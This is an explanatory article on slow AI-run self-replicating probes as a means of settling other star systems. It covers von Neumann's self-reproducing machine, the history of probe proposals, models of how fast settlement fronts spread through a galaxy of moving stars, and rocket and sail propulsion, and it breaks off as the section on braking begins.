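# Slow self-replicating robots as a way to settle other star systems

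## The proposal and where it came from

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that can make working copies of itself from materials at its destination. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle reproduce. Nobody has built one. Advocates think such probes could settle other star systems without the fast ships and human crews that most plans for interstellar travel assume. Robots run by artificial intelligence would fly slowly to a nearby star, refuel and mine the asteroids there, build more robots, and send those on to further stars. The civilisation that started the process would pay for only the first few probes. Settlement here means a working robot industry around the star, whether or not people ever follow.

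A cycle begins with a launch. The probe runs its engine for a small part of the trip and coasts the rest of the way with most of its equipment switched off. It has to brake near the target star. At 300 km/s, it would otherwise cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun (one astronomical unit, or AU) in about six days and then leave the system for good. After braking, the probe heads for an asteroid or comet, where gravity is weak enough that landing and leaving take little energy. There it takes on propellant and unpacks a seed factory, the smallest set of machines that can start local industry and build the rest. The factory digs and refines rock, makes parts, and uses some of them to enlarge itself. When it has grown enough, it assembles a daughter probe, loads it with the stored designs and a seed factory of its own, fuels it and launches it at another star. The old factory can stay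 and launch more probes. Each flight from one star to the next is called a hop, and the time between a probe's arrival and its first launch is called the build time.

"Slow" covers speeds from about 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, to about 1% of the speed of light (c, about 300,000 km/s). Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years (about 270,000 AU) away. Several other stars lie within 10 light-years, so 10 light-years is a convenient reference distance for one hop between stars. Voyager 1, the fastest craft now leaving the Solar System, would take about 175,000 years to travel that far.

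| Speed | Share of c | Time for 4.2 light-years | Time for 10 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 0.00006c | 75,000 years | 175,000 years |
| 30 km/s | 0.0001c | 42,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 300 km/s | 0.001c | 4,200 years | 10,000 years |
| 3,000 km/s | 0.01c | 420 years | 1,000 years |

The slow range runs from 30 km/s, less than twice the speed of a spacecraft from the 1970s, to 0.01c, far faster than any rocket yet flown. Going slowly is attractive because the energy in each kilogram of a moving probe grows with the square of its speed, so 0.01c takes ten thousand times as much as 30 km/s. The drawback is that a slow probe would have to last longer than any machine has ever had to, on the order of 10,000 years, which is roughly as long as people have farmed.

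### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained why one might doubt that a machine can copy itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to carry out that description. A therefore looks more complicated than B, and each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler.

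Von Neumann's way out starts from three devices:

- A constructor, A, which builds any machine when someone supplies it with a written instruction describing that machine.
- A copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, which tells the other two when to act.

The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine called D, which is given an instruction that describes D. The controller first has the constructor follow the instruction to build a second D, without an instruction. It then has the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate in the new machine and releases that machine. The new machine is identical to the original, including the instruction, so it can repeat the process.

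Von Neumann's design uses one instruction in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of orders, and the copier duplicates it as a string of marks. Because the instruction is copied separately, it only has to describe D. If it had to describe the whole machine, including itself, it would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, without end. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, regard this double use as the fundamental point of the design. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene.

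He also showed that the instruction can describe D plus any other machine, F. The whole system then reproduces itself and builds F as a by-product. For a space probe, F might be a telescope, a radio station or anything else the senders wanted at the destination. A mistake in the part of the instruction that describes F changes the by-product without preventing reproduction, while mistakes elsewhere usually prevent it.

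All this shows that a machine can logically make something as complicated as itself, but it leaves most of the engineering unaddressed. Von Neumann placed his machine in a reservoir where ready-made parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers, whereas a probe at an asteroid would find rock, metal and ice. He acknowledged that what he had left out might be the more important half of the problem. His physical model also ignored force and energy, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that he neither built the machine nor completed its design before his death in 1957. They estimate that it would probably need hundreds of thousands or millions of parts. Taylor and Dorin note that the machine also has no means of maintaining itself, so any outside damage could stop it. Even the simpler version that he designed in detail, a pattern of cells on a grid,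 had no working computer implementation until some forty years later.

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a system can make from local materials. Von Neumann's machine makes none of its elementary parts because the reservoir supplies them all, so the question of closure doesn't arise.

### From messenger probes to robot factories

Von Neumann seems never to have proposed sending his self-replicating machine to the stars. Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that he did, and would rather not name the probes after him. The idea of a machine waiting at a distant star came from radio astronomy.

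In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) objected to the first plans to listen for alien radio beacons. If the nearest advanced civilisation were 100 light-years away, he reasoned, it would have about a thousand suitable stars within that range and would be unlikely to run a thousand powerful transmitters for years in case someone was listening. He proposed that it would do better to send each star a modest probe, armoured against meteorites and radiation and powered by starlight. The probe would orbit in the star's temperate zone and listen for signals. It would carry a large store of information and "a complex computer", so that it could hold a conversation on the spot instead of waiting centuries for replies from home.

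Bracewell's 1974 book *The Galactic Club* suggests that a community prepared to wait 1,000 years has no need to hurry, and that 10,000 years of travel might be reasonable (quoted in a reader comment on Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes*, 2026). Covering 10 light-years in 10,000 years requires a speed of 300 km/s. But Bracewell's messenger probe cannot copy itself, so the home civilisation would have to build a thousand probes to reach a thousand stars.

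Who first proposed self-copying messenger probes depends on what counts as a proposal. Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments* traces self-reproducing spacecraft to the British scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929. The computer scientist Michael Arbib took up the idea in 1974, and Freitas and Merkle credit him with the first proposal in the scientific literature. Arbib imagined machines that reproduced each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so that they could spread outward in a sphere without thinning out. He also asked what would happen if they began to mutate.

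Two papers from 1980 gave the idea its present form. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first quantitative engineering study of a complete replicating probe, though its probe cruises at 12% of the speed of light and so is not slow. In a companion study, *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) concluded that self-reproducing probes are better than non-reproducing ones for searches of more than 1,000 stars to distances beyond 100 light-years. For a handful of nearby stars, building a self-copying machine may therefore not be worth the effort.

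Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, used the probes instead to argue that no aliens exist to send them. In a sentence quoted on the site Quotewise, he combined a constructor of roughly human intelligence with "present-day rocket technology" and judged the pair sufficient to explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. This matters for slow settlement because it makes the factory and its computer, rather than the engines, the hard part of interstellar travel. Tipler also saw what von Neumann's by-product could mean at the destination. Once the machine arrives, as Taylor and Dorin quote him, "the entire resources of that solar system become available" to whoever controls it.

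At the WIRED2016 conference, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his early work on neural networks, forecast trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and AI throughout the galaxy a few million years later. (The title of Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* gives the earlier date for the later event.) Unlike Tipler's probes, which work for their senders, Schmidhuber's AIs set their own goals and explore out of curiosity, with no large role for humans. In a speech a year later, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he shortened the time needed to spread through the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years by having the AIs travel as radio signals at the speed of light. However, the signals need receivers, and something slower than light has to carry the first ones out.

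Neither forecast directly supports the case for slow probes. The far side of the galaxy is about 75,000 light-years away, so reaching it in "a few million years" implies an average speed of perhaps 0.02c to 0.03c, including stops to build. That is faster than even the fastest of the slow probes. The 2050 date is a prediction about a kind of factory that nobody has yet run.

### What AI adds

Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, observed that Tipler had replaced the human colonisers of earlier writers with machines because humans are fragile and expensive to support. Centauri Dreams points out that robotic missions within the Solar System are already much cheaper than crewed ones because they don't need life support. Slow interstellar flight widens this gap enormously. A crew crossing 10 light-years at 0.001c would need closed supplies of air, water and food for about 400 generations.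 A machine can switch most of itself off, although it still needs a little power and some way to replace what decays.

An uncrewed programme can also plan on losing most of its ships, which a crewed one cannot. In a passage reprinted by Centauri Dreams, Tipler has the senders build only enough probes to make sure that at least one copies itself in another system. The same reasoning applies to later generations. If each factory launches ten daughter probes and only one in five arrives and replicates, the offspring number (the average number of daughters per probe that do both) is two, and the population doubles with each generation. But launching more probes helps only against failures that affect some probes and not others. If the design calls for a part that no factory can make, none of the probes can replicate.

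A robot 10 light-years from home would wait 20 years for an answer to a question. Tipler thought people at home could keep the probes up to date by radioing them designs for newer devices, and a delay of decades hardly matters for blueprints. But the robot would have to use its own judgement to make repairs, deal with accidents and choose where to dig. This is why his constructor needed something close to human intelligence, and why progress in AI matters more to the proposal than progress in rockets.

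One reader of Centauri Dreams objects that a probe may report back long after the civilisation that launched it has lost interest or ceased to exist. This is a serious objection to slow exploration, since at 30 km/s the first news from a star 10 light-years away would reach home after 100,010 years. It is a weaker objection to settlement, where the aim is to have machines there, but somebody still has to want that enough to pay for the first launches.

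### The argument in six premises

If the following six premises hold, a few launches would be enough to start an industry that spreads from star to star with no further help from home.

1. **Slow flight suffices.** At some speed between 30 km/s and 0.01c, a probe can reach another star and stop there, using engines that its makers can build and its descendants can refuel.
2. **Probes survive.** Enough of them stay on course and in working order through a hop of 10 light-years, which takes from 1,000 years at 0.01c to 100,000 years at 30 km/s.
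3. **Local matter suffices.** The target systems contain propellant and all the necessary elements, in bodies that robots can reach and in forms that they can refine.
4. **Closure is reachable.** The seed factory can turn that matter into every part of a new probe. Parts that it cannot make, which engineers call vitamins, have to come from home, and a chain that depends on them ends when the supply runs out.
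5. **AI can run it.** The machines can carry out the whole cycle without human help, including repairs and problems that no designer foresaw.
6. **Copies stay faithful.** Designs and goals pass from probe to probe over many generations without errors building up until the probes fail or start doing something else.

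## How quickly slow probes could spread through the galaxy

The settlement front is the moving outer edge of the region that the probes have reached. Its speed depends on how long a probe takes to fly to the next star and how long it then takes to launch a daughter probe. If stars stood at even distances and every hop pointed straight outward, the calculation would be simple:

front speed = hop distance ÷ (travel time + build time)

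Michael Hart made this argument in 1975. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Fauchez, 2022) quotes the passage. Hart calculated that ships flying at 0.1c, ten times the upper limit of the slow range, would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years if they never stopped. If they paused at each star for about as long as a flight, the crossing would take roughly twice as long.

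The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a chain of 10-light-year hops needs 10,000 hops to cross it. At 0.01c, each flight takes 1,000 years. If building the next probe takes another 500 years, each cycle takes 1,500 years, so the front moves at about 0.0067c and crosses the galaxy in 15 million years. Nobody knows the real build time, so the table also shows one ten times longer.

| Probe speed | Build time | Flight plus building | Share of cycle spent building | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
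|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 500 years | 1,500 years | 33% | 0.0067c | 15 million years |
| 0.01c | 5,000 years | 6,000 years | 83% | 0.0017c | 60 million years |
| 0.001c (300 km/s) | 500 years | 10,500 years | 5% | 0.00095c | 105 million years |
| 0.001c (300 km/s) | 5,000 years | 15,000 years | 33% | 0.00067c | 150 million years |
| 0.0001c (30 km/s) | 500 years | 100,500 years | 0.5% | 0.0001c | 1 billion years |
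| 0.0001c (30 km/s) | 5,000 years | 105,000 years | 5% | 0.000095c | 1.05 billion years |

At 0.01c with a 5,000-year build time, building takes up most of each flying-and-building cycle. Doubling the probe's speed would shorten the galaxy crossing by only a twelfth, while halving the build time would shorten it by more than 40%. At 30 km/s, flying takes at least 95% of the cycle, so it hardly matters whether building takes 500 years or 5,000.

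*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives a crossing time of about 10 million years at 0.01c. This is the minimum at that speed because it includes only travel time. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and even the slowest probes in the table would cross it in about 1 billion years.

### Why the number of probes can't keep doubling

If self-replication doubled the number of factories every 1,500 years, the total would pass 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy, after 37 doublings. That would be 55,500 years, less time than light takes to cross the galaxy.

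The factories would run out of new stars within reach long before then. After 37 hops of 10 light-years, the front would be at most 370 light-years from home. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius contains about half a million stars. The number of factories would stop doubling even earlier, after about 15 cycles (22,500 years), when there would be about 33,000 factories and about as many stars within 150 light-years.

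From then on, only the factories near the front have anywhere new to send a probe. The number of settled stars grows with the volume of the settled sphere, and even more slowly once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. Launching more daughter probes from each factory can make up for losses, but it can't move the front faster than probes can fly and build.

### Stars that move as fast as the probes

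The simple formula treats the stars as fixed. In fact, stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 km/s, as fast as the slowest probes. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argued that fixed-star models fail badly for slow ships. They tried to find the longest time that settling the galaxy could take, and assumed that:

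- ships travel at 0.0001c (30 km/s), with a maximum range of 10 parsecs (33 light-years);
- each settlement launches one ship every 10,000 years;
- the technology never improves.

A slow ship takes on the order of 100,000 years to reach a nearby star, long enough for its home system to launch ten ships. The stars move about as far as the ships do in that time, so a settled star keeps gaining new neighbours. Wright and colleagues compare this to a gas mixing, with each settled star spreading settlements to the stars it meets. They conclude that the whole galaxy would be settled in 100 million to 1 billion years.

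They describe these assumptions as conservative. The assumed speed and launch rate are, but the assumed endurance is not, because a ship flying 33 light-years at 30 km/s has to work after more than 300,000 years in space.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, built a mathematical model of a front among moving stars and checked it against simulations. Its inputs are:

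- the range of a probe, usually 10 light-years;
- its speed, from 0.001c to 0.1c in the simulations of the front;
- the interval between launches from one system, which they equate with the time to build a probe and set at 100 or 1,000 years when estimating crossing times;
- the share of star systems that probes can settle, f;
- the speed of the stars (30 km/s) and their density near the Sun (0.0023 per cubic light-year).

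The paper includes the share f because good destinations may be rare. Its title alludes to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers reach a formally habitable world but can't live on it.

In the model, a factory with an unsettled system ahead of it and within range launches as soon as a probe is ready. If there is no such system, the factory has to wait until one drifts into range. The average over both cases is

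effective launch time = D × build time + (1 − D) × waiting time

where D is the chance that a suitable target already lies ahead. For a range of 10 light-years, D is 1 − e^(−2.4f), and the waiting time is about 13,800 years divided by f.

If the 0.01c probe with a 500-year build time can settle every system, D is 91% and the effective launch time is about 1,700 years. The front then moves at about 0.003c and crosses the galaxy in 33 million years. This is about twice as long as the simple formula gives, because many hops are shorter than 10 light-years and some factories have to wait. If the probe can settle only one system in ten, D falls to 21% and the effective launch time grows to 138,000 years. Hopping then moves the front at only about 20 km/s, which is slower than the stars move.

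At that point settlement spreads through the motion of the stars, because each settled star carries its factory along. As Carroll-Nellenback told Supercluster, a "fast mover comes through and picks up life". The front advances with the fastest stars, at roughly 100 km/s, and crosses the galaxy in 300 million years. In the model this is the longest possible crossing time, regardless of the probes' range and speed or how rare settleable systems are.

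For probes travelling at 30 km/s, the motion of the stars largely determines how fast settlement spreads, and crossing the galaxy takes about 300 million years instead of the billion that the simple formula gives. Filling in the systems behind the front takes longer. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that crossing and filling in the galaxy would together take about a billion years or less. They calculate that the galaxy is old enough to have filled up from one starting point unless each settlement launches probes less than once every 270 million years. If every system can be settled, launches would be that rare only for probes with a range below 0.071 light-years (4,520 AU).

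The 30 km/s result is less certain than the results for faster probes. The slowest probes in the simulations of the front flew at 300 km/s, so the 30 km/s result comes from the formulas alone. The simulated regions were also only a few hundred light-years across, and settlements in them never died. But the model leaves out the galaxy's rotation and the fast stars of its halo, the sparse cloud of old stars around the disc. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect both to speed up a slow expansion.

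Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2021) went on to simulate a whole galaxy in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III*. According to Centauri Dreams, their ships travelled at 10 km/s, below even the slow range, and could reach about 10 light-years. Each system launched at most one ship every 100,000 years, and its technology died out after 100 million years. Over a simulated billion years, the settlement front sped up towards the crowded centre of the galaxy but stalled in the thinly populated outskirts. The ships also settled a passing halo star, which started a second front far from the first. Slow ships can therefore settle much of a galaxy, but unevenly.

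### Waiting for a star to come close

If stars move, a settlement can also save itself a long flight by waiting for one to pass nearby. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez calculated how much distance this would save. The average wait for a star to come within a distance R is

waiting time = 1 ÷ (star density × encounter speed × πR²)

One estimate assumes an encounter speed of 48 km/s and a density of 0.1 stars per cubic parsec. At those values, a star comes within 1,000 AU only once in 2.8 billion years, but doubling the range cuts the wait to a quarter. If each settlement founds two more, 35 waves of settlement are enough for 100 billion stars. If the waves take 2 billion years in total, half of it spent waiting for stars to approach, the probes need a range of only 13,900 AU (0.22 light-years). Settling only K-dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller and longer-lived than the Sun and make up about 13% of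 stars, requires a range of 1.7 light-years.

A probe at 30 km/s would cover 0.22 light-years in 2,200 years, while a 10-light-year hop would take 100,000 years. The factory then has to last a long time instead of the probe, but it can mine spare material and repair itself while it waits about 14 million years for a star to pass that close. The demands on the engine fall less, because a probe has to match the passing star's speed to stay there, which takes a change of about 48 km/s in an average encounter.

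Haqq-Misra and Fauchez also calculate a faster version, in which probes with a range of 6.9 light-years settle the whole galaxy in only 2 million years. This cannot work because their calculation counts doublings but not distance. Thirty-five hops of 6.9 light-years cover about 240 light-years, and a star moving at 48 km/s drifts only another 320 in 2 million years, so all the settlements would be within about 600 light-years of home. The slower version avoids this because 2 billion years is long enough for stars to mix across the galaxy. It still assumes, as Haqq-Misra and Fauchez state, that each encounter is with an unsettled star.

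### Gaps in a settled galaxy

A front can cross the galaxy and still leave empty systems behind it if settlements don't last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a settlement as dead when it can no longer launch probes, whether because it has collapsed, used up its resources or permanently lost interest. In the long run, new settlements balance dead ones, and the settled share of suitable systems is

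settled share = 1 − (effective launch time ÷ settlement lifetime)

If each settlement lasts a million years and launches a probe every 10,000 years, 99% of suitable systems are settled at any time. At the same launch rate, half are settled if each settlement lasts 20,000 years. If settlements last less than 10,000 years, the average one ends before founding another, and the population should die out.

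Slower flight leaves more systems empty. In the model, a replacement leaves only after a settlement has died, so the system stays empty during the journey. With this delay included, the corrected formula for the share of suitable systems occupied is (lifetime − launch time) / (lifetime + travel time). Suppose factories last 100,000 years, launch every 500 years and send probes 10 light-years. At 0.01c, they would occupy more than 98% of suitable systems. At 30 km/s, they would occupy only about half, because each replacement would take 100,000 years to arrive. Factories could reduce this loss by sending replacements before they were needed.

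The group ran 117 simulations of this balance, each with 10,000 systems and probes that flew at 0.01c with a range of 10 light-years. Some populations survived where the formula predicts they should die out. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but needed an average of 210,000 years to launch probes, and only about 4% of star systems were suitable. Settlements persisted where several suitable systems happened to lie close together, because neighbours could resettle a system after its settlement died out. Large empty regions surrounded these clusters.

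How far this applies to robots depends on what they need. Assuming that 4% of systems are suitable makes sense for settlers looking for a planet like their own. Far more systems should be suitable for a probe that can get what it needs from asteroids or comets, and such gaps would then appear only if its factories were short-lived.

### Models in which the spread crawls or stalls

William Newman and Carl Sagan estimated a much slower spread in 1981, using a population model in which only well-populated planets send out ships. They reasoned that a civilisation has to keep its population growth low to last, and so would take a very long time to fill one planet and move on to the next. Wright and colleagues report that Newman and Sagan found settling the galaxy takes about 100 million years if the population keeps growing strongly, but can take about 10 billion years if it doesn't grow.

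If crossing the galaxy in 10-light-year hops takes 10 billion years, each cycle of flight and building lasts a million years. At 0.01c, the flight takes only 1,000 of those years, and the rest is spent waiting for the population to grow. A robot factory has no planet to fill before it launches probes, but the factory itself must grow. If it needed ten doublings before its first launch, each would have to take almost 100,000 years to make the cycle that long. Machines that grew so slowly would probably wear out faster than they multiplied.

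Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes a similar point about a civilisation of computers, which could start building its next ships on arrival, while the colony was still growing. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) distinguishes the gradual settling of attractive worlds by a living species from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of probes. Wright and colleagues doubt the population argument even for living settlers, since a few ships can't relieve overcrowding at home. Their model needs only one launch every 10,000 years from each settlement, for any reason.

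Newman and Sagan also assumed that a civilisation eventually stops colonising, and this carries over to machines more easily. At 0.01c with a 500-year build time, the front would advance 20,000 light-years in 3 million years, according to the simple formula. If all the probes stopped launching then, most of the galaxy would remain untouched. Wright and colleagues reply that a single motive is unlikely to hold for every settlement at every time, and they call the assumption that one would the "monocultural fallacy". Their reply is strong for scattered human or alien societies but weaker for probes that all carry the same instructions, because these could share a stopping rule or a fault.

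In *The Fermi Paradox* (1998), Landis explained how an expansion might stall even if some colonies try to continue it. The model assumes that ships have a maximum range and that each colony either becomes a coloniser, with probability P, or never does. This makes settlement a percolation problem, mathematically similar to the spread of a liquid through porous rock. If P is below a critical value, every expansion ends after a finite number of colonies, shut in by neighbours that don't colonise. Above that value, the expansion can continue without limit, though it leaves small voids. Near it, both settled and empty regions can be enormous.

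The critical value depends on how many neighbours each colony can reach. For a cubic grid, where each point has six neighbours, *Rigorous Confidence Intervals on Critical Thresholds in 3 Dimensions* (Ball, 2013) puts it between 0.3110 and 0.3118. For stationary stars scattered at random, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that probes with a 10-light-year range can link nearly all suitable systems once about 38% of systems are suitable. A system whose factory never launches probes fails to extend the front, just as an unsuitable system does, so P has to reach about the same value if every system is suitable.

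Landis derived P from the slowness of communication between stars, which would let each colony develop its own culture. Probes that carry the same instructions are less likely to diverge, so for them P is mainly the chance that a probe successfully arrives, builds its factory and launches new probes. The limit on range also applies, because a probe can survive only so long in flight.

Landis's claim that the voids are permanent is harder to accept. His model treats stars as stationary, which is a fair approximation at 0.01c but a poor one at 30 km/s, because drifting stars would carry settlements into the voids. The voids may not last even if the stars are fixed. Centauri Dreams (2012) describes a three-dimensional percolation model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which ships travel at 0.01c. The settlement front advances at about a quarter of that speed and crosses the galaxy in less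 than 50 million years, and most of the large voids fill in.

Landis's colonies also get only one chance per system, because a society that stays put occupies its system and closes it to others. If a robotic factory fails, the asteroids are still available, and a neighbour can send another probe. If one attempt in five succeeds, a single attempt per system falls well short of the 38% needed for a front among fixed stars. Three attempts raise the chance of success to 49%, if the failures are independent.

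## Engines, braking, refuelling and the choice of speed

Each probe has to accelerate, stop at its destination and find propellant for the copies it builds. How hard this is depends on the cruise speed its makers choose. Engines of a kind that already fly are almost good enough for a probe cruising at 30 km/s, but a probe cruising at 0.01c needs an engine that nobody has built.

### Energy and the rocket equation

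A probe's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 30 km/s, each kilogram carries 450 million joules, about a hundred times what a kilogram of TNT releases. At 0.01c, each kilogram carries about as much energy as a one-kiloton bomb releases.

These energies are large but not prohibitive. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) takes 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit for a self-copying payload, following Freitas's 1980 design. At 30 km/s, a payload of that mass has as much kinetic energy as a large power station generates in three days. At 0.01c, it has a little more energy than humanity now uses in a day.

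The harder problem is that a rocket pushes itself forward by throwing material out behind it, and has to carry that material along until then. The rocket equation gives the cost:

mass ratio = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust velocity)

Delta-v is the total change of speed that the rocket has to produce, and the mass ratio is the rocket's fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. Each time delta-v grows by one exhaust velocity, the mass ratio is multiplied by e, about 2.718, because the rocket has to carry the propellant for later burns during the earlier ones. A probe that speeds up and then stops needs a delta-v of twice its cruise speed.

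Ion engines use an electric field to fire charged atoms out of the back. A commentary in Physics Today gives their exhaust velocity as roughly 0.0001c, or 30 km/s. The table compares them with chemical rockets, a more advanced ion engine and a fusion engine that has been proposed but not built.

| Engine | Exhaust velocity | Mass ratio at 30 km/s | Mass ratio at 300 km/s | Mass ratio at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
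| Chemical | 4.4 km/s | 840,000 | 10^59 | 10^592 |
| Ion | 30 km/s | 7.4 | 490 million | 10^87 |
| Advanced ion | 88 km/s | 2.0 | 900 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Fusion | 10,000 km/s | 1.006 | 1.06 | 1.8 |

A probe with a 30 km/s exhaust can reach 30 km/s and stop again if its starting mass is about seven times its empty mass. To reach 0.01c and stop, it would need more kilograms of propellant than there are atoms in the observable universe. The fusion engine would need less than the probe's empty mass in propellant to do this.

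The main engineering problem for a slow probe depends on its speed. At 30 km/s, the engine is within reach, and the hard part is building a machine that still works after 100,000 years. A probe travelling at 0.01c has to last only 1,000 years, but it needs a new kind of engine. Even an intermediate speed of 300 km/s is beyond today's ion engines.

These mass ratios ignore the Sun's gravity and the motion of the target star. Both matter at 30 km/s, since the star may be moving as fast as the probe, but neither matters much at 0.01c.

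### Leaving the Solar System

The fastest spacecraft to leave the solar system so far have used chemical rockets and gravity assists, in which a spacecraft swings past a moving planet and picks up some of its speed. They left at about 15 to 20 km/s, according to *Propulsion Trades for a 2035–2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (Turyshev, 2026). Turyshev, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared ways to get a telescope to 650 AU within a few decades, which takes about 100 to 155 km/s. His comparison is a good guide to what engineers might build next, although none of his spacecraft has to stop.

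One way to leave faster is to fire the engine close to the Sun. A spacecraft falling inward moves fastest at its closest approach, and the same burn adds more energy to a fast spacecraft than to a slow one. This is the Oberth effect. The speed left over after climbing away from the Sun is

departure speed = √(2 × speed at closest approach × burn + burn²)

At 0.02 AU, the spacecraft passes the Sun at about 300 km/s, so a burn of 15 km/s gives it a departure speed of 95 km/s. A chemical rocket would need an ideal mass ratio of about 30 for this burn, which Turyshev considers prohibitive for a real rocket stage. A nuclear thermal rocket, which heats hydrogen in a reactor, has about twice the exhaust velocity and would need a mass ratio of about 5.5. But it would have to keep its hydrogen cold in sunlight 2,500 times as strong as at Earth, and no nuclear thermal rocket has flown. The latest American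 attempt, DRACO, ended in 2025 because of high costs and the difficulty of safe ground tests, according to the news summary *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026).

Nuclear electric propulsion uses a reactor to power ion engines, which produce tiny thrust but can run for years. Turyshev models a 20-tonne spacecraft with an 800 kg payload and an exhaust velocity of 88 km/s. It reaches 112 to 155 km/s after 11 to 21 years of thrust, depending on how light its power system is. These speeds require mass ratios of 3.6 to 5.8. A spacecraft carrying a 500-tonne seed factory in the same proportions would weigh 12,500 tonnes.

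Parts of this technology are well advanced. In the longest test Turyshev cites, an ion engine ran for more than 50,000 hours and used about 900 kg of xenon. His spacecraft would need about 40 engines, each using less than half that amount. But they would have to work at much higher voltages, alongside large radiators for the reactor's waste heat, and would need 120 to 270 kilowatts of electricity. Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a test spacecraft that NASA (2026) aims to launch in 2028, has a reactor of at least 20 kilowatts. NASA completed a major review of the mission in November 2026.

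Solar sails avoid the rocket equation because sunlight pushes on a thin reflective sheet. Turyshev calculates that a sail opened at 0.05 AU from the Sun can leave the solar system at 105 km/s if the whole spacecraft weighs no more than 4.9 grams per square metre of sail. A 100 kg spacecraft would need a square sail 142 metres on a side. The sails flown so far were only about a tenth as wide and never opened so close to the Sun. A 500-tonne seed factory would need a sail 10 km on a side to reach the same speed.

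Sails and other outside pushes can reach 0.01c and more, but only with very small payloads:

- Scientific American's *Could Carbon-Foam Probes Sail to Nearby Stars?* reports on a hollow carbon-foam sphere carrying one gram. Released at 0.04 AU, it would reach about 6,900 km/s, or 0.023c.
- Breakthrough Starshot planned to push paperclip-weight spacecraft to 0.2c with 100 gigawatts of laser light. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* tells how the project ended when its funder moved on.
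- Osmanov (2026), in *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*, calculates that the magnetic field of a spinning neutron star could fling out probes at 0.04c or faster. The probes would be at most a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

None of these could carry a seed factory that weighs tonnes. For a heavy probe at 0.01c, fusion is the main candidate, though no fusion engine has flown. *Project Longshot*, a design study by Beals, Beaulieu and colleagues at the US Naval Academy, proposed an engine driven by a series of small fusion explosions. According to *Project longshot, an unmanned interstellar probe to Alpha Centauri* (2008), a blog post that reproduces the study's summary, the engine would have an exhaust velocity of about 10,000 km/s and the probe would reach Alpha Centauri in about 100 years. That is an average of 0.04c, so the same engine would not have to accelerate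 a slow probe as much.

### An 80,000-year flight to Alpha Centauri

In September 2026, a nonprofit group near Seattle announced plans for a spacecraft that would fly to another star using ordinary solar panels and ion engines. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) gives the craft's expected mass as 100 to 200 kg, including a payload of at least 1 kg in a box 10 cm across. The group wants to launch it by the end of 2029 for less than $15 million.

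Fermi Explorer would first spend a year and a half leaving the Earth. It would then slow down so that its orbit dipped to 0.42 AU from the Sun, inside the orbit of Mercury for part of each circuit, and fire its engines mainly during these close passes. Its small solar panels would collect several times as much light there as at the Earth, and each burn would add more orbital energy because the spacecraft would be moving faster (the Oberth effect). After about 12 years of this, it would escape the Sun and cruise at about 24 km/s, slightly below the slow range. Co-founder Philip Johnston told Payload that an AI system at the laboratory Physical Superintelligence found this route in a week, after the group had spent three months on the problem.

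Below Knight's *This tiny space mission wants to reach Alpha Centauri, in about 80,000 years*, a reader quotes the abstract of a feasibility report by the same AI system. According to the report, no route works for a 100 kg spacecraft starting from low Earth orbit. The plan works at 100 kg from a higher orbit, or at about 150 kg from low orbit with thin margins. The report's median cost estimate is about $16 million, and the 2029 date depends on further testing of the engines.

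A flight to another star at nearly 30 km/s may cost less than many communications satellites. But Fermi Explorer would lose power as it left the Solar System, so it would not be working when it arrived. It would also not stop. According to GeekWire, it would pass through Alpha Centauri at 17.9 km/s. The only requirement in the feasibility report is that it pass within 2,600 AU of the stars, which is hundreds of times too far away to reach an asteroid near them.

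Power for braking is much harder to provide than the missing propellant. Shedding 17.9 km/s with a 30 km/s exhaust takes a mass ratio of only 1.8. But at that speed, the spacecraft would cover the last 5 AU to the star in about 16 months, far less than the 12 years its solar-powered engines need for departure. Like most slow probes with ion engines, it would have to start braking where sunlight is too weak to power the engines, using a reactor that had survived the journey.

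### Stopping at the other end

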